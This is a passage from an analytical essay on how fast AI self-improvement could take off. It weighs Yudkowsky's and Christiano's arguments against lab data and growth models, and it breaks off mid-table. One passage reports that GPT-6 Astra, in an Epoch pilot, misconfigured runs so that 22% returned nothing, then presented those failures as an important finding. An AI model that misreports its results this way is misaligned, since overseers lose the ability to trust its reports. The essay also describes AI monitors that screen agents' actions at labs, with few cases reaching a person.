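The threshold could be well below genius. Good imagined a machine that surpassed every person at everything. Yudkowsky considers that sufficient but far more than necessary, because natural selection built humans without being able to write a computer science paper. His median guess for the threshold was an AI much better than a program that tidies up other programs, but significantly weaker than a fast AI version of the mathematician John von Neumann running on many computers at once. He also took seriously the possibility that partial intelligence would be of little use, just as mice would do no better than chance at redesigning mice. In that case people would have to do nearly all the work until AI could compete with human computer scientists, and *k* would stay near zero until late.

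Yudkowsky was less definite in 2013 about how long the explosion would take. He wrote that a self-improving AI might need months or years to become superintelligent, or days or seconds. He thought some AIs might take centuries, but argued that a project that starts later and grows faster will overtake them, so a slow takeoff would not win by starting first. Christiano argues the opposite, that the system needing a month beats the system needing a day. Both arguments depend on how far apart the two systems arrive.

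### A month or an hour

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued from human history that AI mediocre at self-improvement would appear only shortly before AI that is great at it. He said that over the last 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms, people went from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to put together AI. He inferred that the gap between the two kinds of AI would be a month, or possibly an hour, and thought it made little difference which.

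The comparison gives a length of time for AI only if we choose a period of evolution to measure the 10,000 years against, and the history of evolution doesn't show which period suits AI. *Homo erectus* lived about 1.8 million years ago, and 10,000 years is one part in 180 of that. The same fraction of the 70 years since AI research began is nearly five months. If we instead use the roughly 500 million years that animals have had brains, 10,000 years is one part in 50,000, and the same fraction of 70 years is about 12 hours.

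Christiano answers with the crossover argument, which he also applied to culture overtaking genetic evolution. The 10,000 years look short at evolution's pace because culture had already become much faster, but they span about 400 human generations, the timescale relevant to culture. If AI is still working at about human speed when it overtakes people, as Christiano expects, the interval should be judged at a human pace and should be long enough for people to notice.

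The model of *k* can show how this works if research itself raises *k*. Suppose people working alone would raise it by 0.1 a year, and that it rises faster as research speeds up. Assume also that rounds are short enough for the pace to stay close to 1/(1 − k). The time needed to reach a given value of *k* is then

t = (1 − (1 − k)²) / 0.2 years

*k* takes three years and nine months to reach 0.5, at which point AI-driven improvements match those made by people and the pace has doubled. It reaches the threshold 15 months later. Without this extra feedback, that last stage would have taken five years, so Yudkowsky is right that feedback compresses it. But the compression is limited, because whatever rate people start with, going from 0.5 to the threshold takes a third as long as going from zero to 0.5. The last stage could take a month only if the first took three months, or an hour only if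 the first took three hours.

Yudkowsky can answer this by denying that each piece of research raises *k* by a similar amount. Ten years of work might leave *k* near 0.1, and then one discovery, or one very large purchase of processors, might raise it to 1.5. There would be no long second half, because *k* would jump past the values in between. Christiano would have to reply that someone had already found a weaker version of the discovery or bought half as many processors.

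Yudkowsky and Christiano can both accept that progress is continuous. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's essay used "before" to imply five years before rather than five days before, without justifying the longer gap. He was right that the word alone can't settle it. A pile with a factor of 0.999 comes before one with 1.001 whether the builders work for a month or an afternoon, and AI that doubles the pace of research can come before a takeoff by five years or by four weeks. The disagreement is about calendar time, specifically how fast people and AI raise *k* as it nears 1 and how long each round of improvement takes.

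## The argument that a nearly complete system may be useless

Yudkowsky's threshold argument leaves some room for weaker AI to help, because research speeds up as feedback approaches the self-sustaining level. He also argues that weaker AI may not help at all. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he imagined an AI built on 19 of the 20 crucial insights behind a later, world-changing system. He denied that 95% of the insights would give it 95% of the later system's intelligence, and he saw no grounds for expecting even 10% of the later system's effect.

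One of his examples was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Very little of it was new if you count all its components, including the chips and the standard network parts, yet it broke the trend in how well programs played Go.

The percentages are figurative, since nobody can count insights. Yudkowsky also said his scenarios were counterexamples, not forecasts. They show that a precursor can have nearly all of the technology without nearly all of the effect, but not how likely this is for AI. That depends on why the effect would be missing. The precursor might lack a component that everything else needs, or a general ability that opens many fields at once. Or the system that matters might come from a line of research that hardly anyone was funding.

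### A missing component

Yudkowsky first compared a nearly complete system to an electrical device that does nothing until somebody fits the plug, then withdrew this as a bad analogy. He preferred the example of an AI system that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about batch normalisation, a technique from 2015 that rescales the signals passing between the layers of a neural network. It takes a few lines of code and enables some deep networks to train well when they would otherwise barely learn.

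An AI company could be in the same position with an automated researcher. Its prototype might lack only one part and still produce gibberish, so the staff would keep working without it. Once a few more lines of code supplied the missing part, the system could do their jobs. The precursor would have existed without helping to build its successor, and nobody tracking the pace of research would have had any warning.

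Christiano replied that this will happen "all the time for individual AI projects" but not for the best systems of the day, because the people working on those have already made the easy large gains.

A broken prototype does no research, but the staff can still use the best system that works. The size of the jump therefore depends on how far the repaired prototype surpasses that system. In 2021 the best working system was Codex, which Christiano considered not yet useful. By 2026 it was a system like Claude, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing most of the company's code. A new design now has to beat a much better assistant to cause a jump.

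Yudkowsky asked whether graphs of AI performance against scale would jump if one added transformers, the network design behind today's leading language models. Christiano didn't expect them to jump much, though he had only one good graph in mind. His answer is useful evidence because the transformer is about as strong a candidate for a crucial missing part as AI has had. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive design might also make little difference on familiar tasks at first, while improving much faster on tasks that few people test. That is possible, but it makes his claim harder to check in advance.

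Christiano allowed for large gains when a newcomer is improving faster than the leader. The outcome then depends on whether people switch to the new approach while it is still slightly worse than the old one, or only once it is far ahead. He bet that they switch early.

### A general ability that opens many fields

Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. He pointed out that no other primate can drive a car with even ten times a person's accident rate, and that chimpanzees can't build a spaceship that gets a tenth of the way to the Moon.

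Yudkowsky's explanation is that chimpanzees' intelligence isn't general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and more, and no animal evolved to do any of these. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but they could also learn these other fields. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, so he infers that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee's design can make a great many fields learnable at once.

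AI research also draws on many fields, including programming, statistics, chip design and experimental design. An AI without general ability might be too bad at all of them to be worth using, even if it had nearly the right parts, and one small change might then make it good at all of them.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, while engineers are, which limits how much can be inferred from chimpanzees. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that intelligence arrives in jumps even when designers are aiming for it. Suppose also that if it doesn't, evolution still had a 50% chance of producing a jump by accident, because it was selecting for something else. Learning about chimpanzees and humans can then at most double the odds, from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 18%. If the chance of an accidental jump was only 10%, the odds can rise at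 most tenfold, which raises the probability to 53%.

These figures are made up, but they illustrate what the two disagree about. Christiano thinks the accident was quite likely. Yudkowsky thinks that theories made to explain away the few awkward examples are often unlikely to be true. He adds that, accident or not, humans show that such a design exists for engineers to find.

Christiano expects engineers to find it early, in a weak form. Yudkowsky thought it "very plausibly true" that the first general AI would be weaker than a person. But he said that developers could soon give it far more computing power, and that it might already have skills that early humans lacked, such as Codex's ability to write code.

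That last point supports both sides. An AI that already codes well gains more from becoming general than an ape would, but it has also been useful to researchers before becoming general, as Christiano predicted.

There are signs that AI systems now have weak research ability. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called it the automated research intern he had wanted. Pachocki was praising his own company's product, but a system with an intern's ability is roughly what Christiano's argument requires at this stage.

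### A path that most of the money has missed

Yudkowsky put the condition in dollars, saying that if Christiano is right, nobody can spend $1 billion on computing power for the key path to general AI before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. He thinks rules like this often fail in technology. The Wright brothers' aircraft was a tiny part of all spending on vehicles, and the first atomic pile was a tiny part of all military research. Many companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but he knew of no other team of about 15 people with access to a large company's chips that was trying to build anything like it.

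Yudkowsky borrows the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for things that people could find out but few know. If the path to general AI is a secret, a small project's early versions might be useless while its final version overtakes everyone else's systems. Mainstream AI could already have sped up mainstream research by then, and the small project could have used the same coding tools as everyone else. In that case, weaker AI would speed up research first, as Christiano claims, but this would not make the takeoff more gradual, as he also claims it would.

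Christiano accepted that his view depends on the path being crowded, but he expected it to be. He doubted that a component could help with general problem solving without also helping with the other things people do with machine learning, "since it's all the same stuff", so he thought people would notice it early. He attributed AlphaGo's jump to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers, and thought the jump was equal to only a few years of ordinary progress. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research went from $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in one year.

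So far, the systems that do AI research have been the main products of the best-funded companies, which supports Christiano. But it is hard to rule out a secret by looking at where everyone already works. Anthropic notes that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, with small improvements in between. If such ideas come at random about once every five years, there is a one-in-three chance of at least one in the next two. Most of them needn't cause a jump, and the transformer apparently didn't.

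### AI research as a bundle of tasks

The main reason to doubt that a nearly complete AI researcher would be useless is that people can supply a skill it lacks. An AI that writes good code but can't choose experiments is still useful to a researcher who can, so coding help is valuable long before AI has research judgement. A missing skill differs from a missing component in the AI's design, which may make the whole system fail.

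METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an example of AI help increasing gradually. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speedup is far smaller than the difference between a device that doesn't work and one that does. However, the study was a pilot with a single, clearly defined task, and it didn't include a group working without AI.

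Individual tasks do have thresholds. Yudkowsky pointed out that the first version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, wasn't good enough to start replacing other methods, but the second was. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found something similar when it tested models on its own staff's work. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as failure because a person must still find and fix the mistakes. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and it now partly automates that task.

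AI tends to cross these thresholds at different times for different tasks, so an organisation's work as a whole can speed up gradually even if AI takes over each task abruptly. The overall pace jumps only if AI crosses many thresholds at about the same time, or if one missing skill was holding back all the others.

Supervision also affects how useful such a system is. Suppose a project takes 50 decisions and one bad decision ruins it if nobody notices. An AI that gets 95% of decisions right will finish only about 8% of projects alone. If a researcher checks its work after every ten decisions and has it redo any stretch that contains a mistake, it will finish every project, though it will need about 84 decisions on average instead of 50.

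| Decisions the AI gets right | Projects it finishes alone | Decisions per project with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 143 |
| 95% | 8% | 84 |
| 99% | 61% | 55 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 51 |

The example assumes that mistakes are independent and that the researcher catches all of them. A steady improvement from 95% to 99% looks gradual for the supervised AI, which becomes about 1.5 times as efficient, but abrupt for the AI working alone, which goes from finishing one project in 13 to finishing three in five. Christiano's prediction is about people and AI together, so the last column is the relevant one. Yudkowsky is thinking of an AI that no longer needs people, so the middle column matters more for his argument.

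### Research judgement as the missing skill

The main skill people still supply in AI research is judgement, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Models are already far better than people at some work with a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

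Anthropic compared Claude models' judgement with its researchers' at 129 moments from the researchers' real sessions with Claude in early 2026. At each one, the researcher had taken what turned out to be a detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for the best model from November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best from April 2026.

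Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so the 51% doesn't mean that Claude had caught up with researchers. A model could win at most of these moments and still lose at most others. The rise of 13 points is more informative, but with 129 cases, chance could shift either of the two percentages being compared by eight or nine points. The judge may also have favoured Claude's answers, though if it favoured all the models equally, that wouldn't explain the rise.

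Even so, a model that does better at some detours could already be useful as a second opinion, if the researcher can recognise good advice. Partial skill at judgement may therefore help, as partial skill at coding does.

In Epoch's next test, none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still not be good enough to take over a person's work.

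In Epoch's October test, Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A researcher who checked the setup could have saved the experiment, but an AI working alone might have based its next ten experiments on the mistake.

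Tests closer to AI research give similar results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a test in which five models had 12 hours and powerful chips to devise their own experiments on machine-learning problems. All five fell below the target. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

Models do better when people choose the problem and define success. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, designing all their own experiments. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and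 the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic argues that research will keep accelerating even if Claude never develops good judgement, because each researcher can direct more and more work. It also acknowledges that judgement might not come from more data and computing power, and that progress could stall until somebody finds a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, but one could lead to the kind of jump that Yudkowsky expects. Companies would have years to improve AI at everything except judgement, and whoever found the missing idea could add it to systems that were already superhuman at the rest. A gradual rise in judgement, like the one from 51% to 64%, would instead let people hand over decisions a few at a time.

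## The argument that useful AI will not be used in time

A company that could hand research decisions over to AI might not do so, or might do it too late to matter. In his 2018 essay, Christiano wrote that deployment lag will shrink gradually, since current AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast, and AI in between will take an intermediate time. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that much of the lag comes from regulation, bureaucracy and companies' slowness to adopt anything new. He doubted that better AI would shorten it much until AI was good enough to bypass the people in charge.

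He pointed out that governments could already raise world output enormously by opening borders and letting people build houses. They forbid both, so he expected them to forbid AIs from building houses too. Even flawless machine translation, which might arrive years before general AI, would remove only one of the barriers to trade and migration. He returned several times to the example of vaccines, which by 2021 people could design in a day but then spent years getting permission to sell. An AI that cut the design time to an hour would therefore make little difference.

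Yudkowsky thought the economy "rejects improvement based on small amounts of cleverness" and rewards cleverness only when there is enough to get past the bureaucracy. A 10% better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have failed because e-gold was already illegal. Somebody had to invent Bitcoin, which held regulators off long enough to grow. If he is right, institutions add their own threshold, so AI's abilities could rise smoothly for years before their effects arrive all at once.

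He also expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, far more advanced than anything on sale. He said the company that built it could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car.

In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, DeepMind tentatively uses a precursor to help build smaller AIs in a dozen experiments. Staff then set the next version to work on itself, get something much better at building AI, and excitedly give it ten times the computing power. The weaker version is used too briefly to speed up the field. Yudkowsky added that a slightly worse AI may not produce a result exciting enough to persuade a board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. Its owners may also keep its abilities quiet to avoid unwelcome attention.

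### Journal editors and other gatekeepers

Christiano's prediction of a doubled pace covers the entire field. Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors who approve papers, and whether Christiano's view ruled out a takeoff if AI sped up everything except the editors. Christiano accepted that a dominant human gatekeeper would prove him wrong.

Journal editors pose little problem for Christiano's argument, because an AI company can use a result immediately, whether or not it is published. But research also needs approval from people within the company. Someone has to allot chips to an experiment, and someone has to accept new code before it goes into the software that trains the next model. These people can change how they work without a regulator's approval, but they can still fall behind.

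A gatekeeper who delays a weaker AI system will also delay the stronger one that follows, unless something changes in between. Research speeds up gradually if people hand over approvals a few at a time, but it can speed up suddenly if they keep reviewing everything themselves until a system arrives that can do without them. Christiano argued that by the time people leave a process altogether, they will be adding little to it. Yudkowsky replied that this did not describe well how cars replaced horses, or how programs overtook people at Go.

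### How many people have to adopt it

When Yudkowsky suggested that big companies might not adopt the predecessors of a powerful prototype, Christiano replied that Google alone was about 1% of the US economy, and that in his scenario Google and its peers would make up 10% to 20%. A large share of the economy could therefore adopt these systems without many people being involved.

For AI to speed up AI research, only the companies that build the systems need to use them, and they don't need a licence to try a coding tool on their own code. Yudkowsky's argument about regulation hardly applies here, and he came close to saying so. In a discussion about betting on a sudden jump in income from AI, he said he would pick a relatively unregulated industry, and gave Codex as an example.

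Christiano also answered the self-driving car example. He thought self-driving cars would probably be common by then, so the question was how quickly technical improvements could reach cars already on the road. The same applies to coding assistants. A company has to approve its first one, connect it to its systems and teach people to use it, but replacing the model inside it takes much less work. The lag can therefore shrink even if institutions are no faster to accept new kinds of product.

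In the wider economy, there is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view. In its September 2025 Economic Index, Anthropic found that use of Claude closely tracked countries' incomes. People in Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as the country's population would predict, and people in Nigeria 0.2 times as much. Mythos Preview, a Claude model from 2026, found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software in the first weeks of a project called Glasswing. According to Anthropic, the difficulty then became patching them fast enough. As in Yudkowsky's vaccine example, AI did its part quickly and everyone else took longer.

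Programmers have been faster to adopt AI. On GitHub, the main site for sharing software, the share of projects with activity from coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to an Anthropic study of about 400,000 coding sessions. GitHub received about one billion code submissions in 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

METR (2026) saw the same change in an experiment on how much AI speeds up developers. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speedup too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and thought this affected who took part. Still, developers who turn down paid work because they don't want to work without AI are no longer slow to adopt it.

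### Use inside AI companies

Anthropic (2025) surveyed the company's own engineers and researchers and described them as among the earliest adopters of AI. Before February 2025, when the company launched a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. This is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code, and the rest includes code that ordinary software generates automatically. The company's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

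The change took about 15 months, during which Anthropic released several stronger models. As Yudkowsky expected, better models kept arriving before the staff had made full use of the old ones. This barely weakened Christiano's case, because people who had learned to work with one model could carry on with the next.

A share of code isn't a share of research, which also includes planning experiments and interpreting them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore proposes tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. Between March and August 2026, the proportion that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% to 26%, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

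The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. It runs from no AI involvement, through AI that assists, collaborates or leads, to AI that needs no people. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic applied it. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation. None of the work reached the top level, but more than 90% was at the collaboration level or above.

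The rise from 1% to 26% in five months may overstate how abruptly the work changed, because a task counts towards the figure only once AI leads it. If AI goes from doing most of a task to doing nearly all of it, the task starts to count, though the working day may change little. Most of the work that AI now leads probably went through a stage of collaboration first, and Christiano's argument requires that stage.

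Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI and Google describing similar habits in statements that METR published in May 2026. OpenAI reported using AI in practically every part of the company, and said that code-running agents help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google reported using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or finding research ideas.

These are the companies' own accounts, and the statements from OpenAI and Google are too general to show how much work AI does. But they make it hard to argue that large AI companies will neglect to use AI on their own research. Heavy use doesn't guarantee a large speedup, though. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

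### Delays that remain

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as staff began to submit much more code. The company now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. The checks in use at the time had missed all of those bugs, so this is a real gain, but an AI reviewer that misses two thirds of them can't yet replace people.

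Work also queues up outside code review. Anthropic's employees produce more ideas, tools and projects with AI than the company can pursue, so people spend more of their attention choosing among them.

People already review only a tiny part of what AI agents do at Anthropic. According to IT之家, one automated system checks the agents' actions before they happen, and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August. Another checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but only about 50 of those go to a person. If people had to read every flagged transcript, they would have 2,000 times as many to read. Anthropic has avoided that bottleneck by letting AI do nearly all the checking.

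METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is some evidence against a dominant gatekeeper, though METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems.

Training would still cause delay even if everyone at the company approved everything immediately. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In Christiano's series of doublings, which take 12 months, then 6, then 3, the third takes as long as a three-month training run. If each further doubling needed a new three-month run, the intervals would stop shrinking, but the pace of research would still rise sixteenfold every year.

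Companies can partly avoid the wait. They can repeatedly improve an existing model with further training, or find more efficient ways to reach the same ability. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. People can also use AI to improve the surrounding software during a training run.

### Internal use before release

The gap between internal use and public release delays everyone except the company that built the model. On a chart of its code output, Anthropic marks when Mythos Preview became available internally and when it was later released. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much the model increased their output. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an online essay, dates the model to 7 April. Staff therefore had it at least a week earlier, and probably longer, since they had used it enough to answer the question.

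This gap can make progress look more abrupt from outside. From a graph, the essay estimates that Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher on an index of AI capabilities than Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. A gain that size had previously taken about six months. People inside the company may have seen some of the steps in between. In 2021, Christiano said he expected Codex's usefulness to increase smoothly, with the size of the steps depending on arbitrary release decisions. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared suddenly, but he was comparing it with assistants already in public use, not with earlier prototypes inside OpenAI.

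Chan and colleagues warn that because companies use new systems internally first, they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Outside checks only partly solve this problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

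If that explanation is right, Anthropic has useful methods that its competitors lack. Its research can then speed up more than the field's, but Christiano's prediction is about the whole field. Yudkowsky's prototype that nobody has adopted could exist in a weaker form, as a system that one company uses heavily and the others have never seen.

### When a delay ends suddenly

Human review might lead to Christiano's exception, in which people withhold AI from research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and a hard takeoff follows once they stop. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, with 20 for human review and 80 for everything else. AI speeds up the 80 days but not the 20, and then the company stops waiting for human review. The table gives the project's pace as a multiple of its original pace.

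| Speedup of everything except review | Pace with human review | Pace without it | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 times |
| 4 times | 2.5 | 5 | 2 times |
| 20 times | 4.2 | 25 | 6 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 125 | 26 times |

The longer the company waits to drop human review, the larger the jump. In the bottom rows, research with human review stays just under five times its original pace while AI gets far better at everything else. Anyone watching only the pace would think that progress in automation had nearly stopped.

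Lorica reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. If AI had doubled the pace of the whole project in this example, ending review would raise the speedup from 2 times to about 3.3 times, a noticeable jump but far short of an explosion. The example's proportions are invented. The larger jumps in the table are also unlikely because the 80 days include experiments that need scarce chips, and AI would have trouble speeding all of them up a hundredfold.

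Most human review also doesn't fit Christiano's exception, because companies keep it mainly due to a limit in AI's abilities, which is that AI still makes mistakes. As AI makes fewer mistakes, companies can first stop reviewing simple changes and later important ones, which spreads the gain over time. A jump becomes more likely if trust lags far behind ability, so that people keep checking every line for a year or two after they could safely have stopped. A competitor that stops checking could then force everyone else to do the same within weeks.

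The delay from a long training run is harder to remove all at once, because people changing their minds doesn't make the computation finish sooner. Removing it would take a discovery, such as a way to keep adding large improvements to a finished model. Such a discovery could cause a jump, but so could any big enough insight, and Christiano would expect somebody to have found a weaker version first.

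An international agreement could come much closer to the exception. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause development if other leading companies verifiably did the same, and says a credible pause must specify what ends it. If such an agreement barred companies from using AI in AI research but let people keep improving AI by hand, unused ability would build up until the ban ended. Less would build up if the agreement stopped the development of stronger models, although companies might still accumulate chips. Either way, the terms for ending the agreement would partly determine the size of the jump. Governments could let companies resume using AI for one kind of research task at a time, and see how much faster the work went before allowing the next.

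## What growth models say about acceleration before and after full automation

AI research could speed up for years before AI can do all of it, as Christiano expects, and the takeoff that follows could still last only months. Several growth models produce this combination. In each, AI gradually takes over research, and faster research produces better AI. To calculate how long each stage lasts, the modeller needs numbers for things that Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly argued about through examples, such as how quickly good ideas run out and how much research depends on chips.

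Tom Davidson published an early model of this kind in 2023, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In the model, AI's abilities depend on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. As both grow, AI can do more kinds of work, including research on chips and algorithms, so both grow faster. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to 100%.

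The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, predicted a shorter takeoff in April 2025. Its *Takeoff Forecast*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*. They guessed that AI able to match a company's best programmers would make algorithms improve about five times as fast, and AI able to match its best researchers about 25 times as fast. They expected roughly a year between the automated programmer and superintelligence. The project has since replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model. The model's first version put full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier forecast had, mainly because the forecasters now expected smaller speedups before that point.

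### When people do a shrinking share of the work

A short calculation shows how early acceleration can go with a fast ending. Imagine that AI does a share *f* of research tasks in no time, while the other tasks take as long as before. Research then runs at

1 / (1 − f)

times its original pace. This has the same form as the speedup in the model of the feedback factor *k*, but *f* is a share of tasks. The table shows what happens if *f* rises evenly from 0 to 1 over five years.

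| Tasks AI does | Pace of research | Time left until full automation | Research done so far, in years at the original pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 4 years | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 times | 2½ years | 3.5 |
| 90% | 10 times | 6 months | 11.5 |
| 99% | 100 times | 18 days | 23 |

The pace of research doubles after 30 months, again after 15 more, and again after another seven and a half. These intervals halve, as Christiano's 12, 6 and 3 months do. As the pace rises from 10 to 100 times its starting level, researchers do as much work in under six months as they did in the previous four and a half years. The share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly throughout, so someone tracking only that share would see no acceleration.

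The straight line also depends on each halving of the human share taking the same amount of research, about three and a half years' worth, so that going from 2% to 1% is as hard as going from 100% to 50%. If every percentage point took the same amount of research, faster research would bring full automation forward from five years to two and a half, and the pace would pass ten times its starting level only nine days before full automation. In that case, early acceleration makes the final rise steeper. If each halving took twice as much research as the last, the pace would double every two and a half years and automation would never quite be complete.

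The formula also assumes that people move to whatever work AI can't do. If ten specialists each handle one stage of every project and AI takes over five stages, the other five still run at their old speed. Research doesn't speed up until the displaced specialists learn to help with those remaining stages, at which point the pace doubles. A company that can't retrain its programmers to design experiments will get a smaller speedup than the one in the table.

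Researchers can get more than the table suggests if they can change how they work. They might run a hundred cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when tasks must come in fixed proportions and rises as one task can more easily replace another. For values below 1, and with AI's own tasks taking no time, the speedup becomes

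(1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ is ½, research runs twice as fast three and a half years before full automation, ten times as fast 19 months before, and a hundred times as fast six months before. Greater flexibility (a higher σ) thus spreads much of the acceleration over earlier years.

AI will also take some time to do its tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it does, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. If AI does 90% of the tasks ten times as fast as people, and research needs the tasks in fixed proportions, research runs 5.3 times as fast, compared with ten times if AI's tasks took no time.

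### The equation for full automation

When AI can do every task, there is no human share left to hold research back. Whether progress then accelerates depends on whether better AI adds research labour faster than new ideas get harder to find. Most of the recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

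*A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to more labour, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

After full automation, software also determines how much labour there is. If an improvement halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. *E* therefore grows in proportion to *A*, and with the constants left out the equation becomes

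dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate of *A* is A^(λ−β), and the returns to research effort, *r*, are the ratio λ/β. As software improves, the growth rate rises if *r* is above 1, stays constant if *r* is 1, and falls if *r* is below 1.

The assumption that labour grows in step with software is simplest to apply to improvements that make AI cheaper to run. Other improvements make AI more capable, and Chan and colleagues assume that these add effective researchers in the same proportion, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. Many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in ability would be worth more than the equation implies.

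Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only one lies entirely above 1, so the data favour acceleration but don't establish it.

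### How research gets ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how soon progress would become ten times as fast after full automation, if nothing but harder ideas got in the way:

1. Averaging over the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling takes about 76% as long.
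3. A tenfold rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of training.
5. The nine doublings together take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

By then, a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. The result depends heavily on *r*, so the next table repeats the calculation for other values of *r*, with β fixed at 1 and no rounding of the number of doublings.

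| Returns to research effort (*r*) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115% | Never, because progress slows |
| 1.0 | 100% | Never |
| 1.2 | 87% | 31 months |
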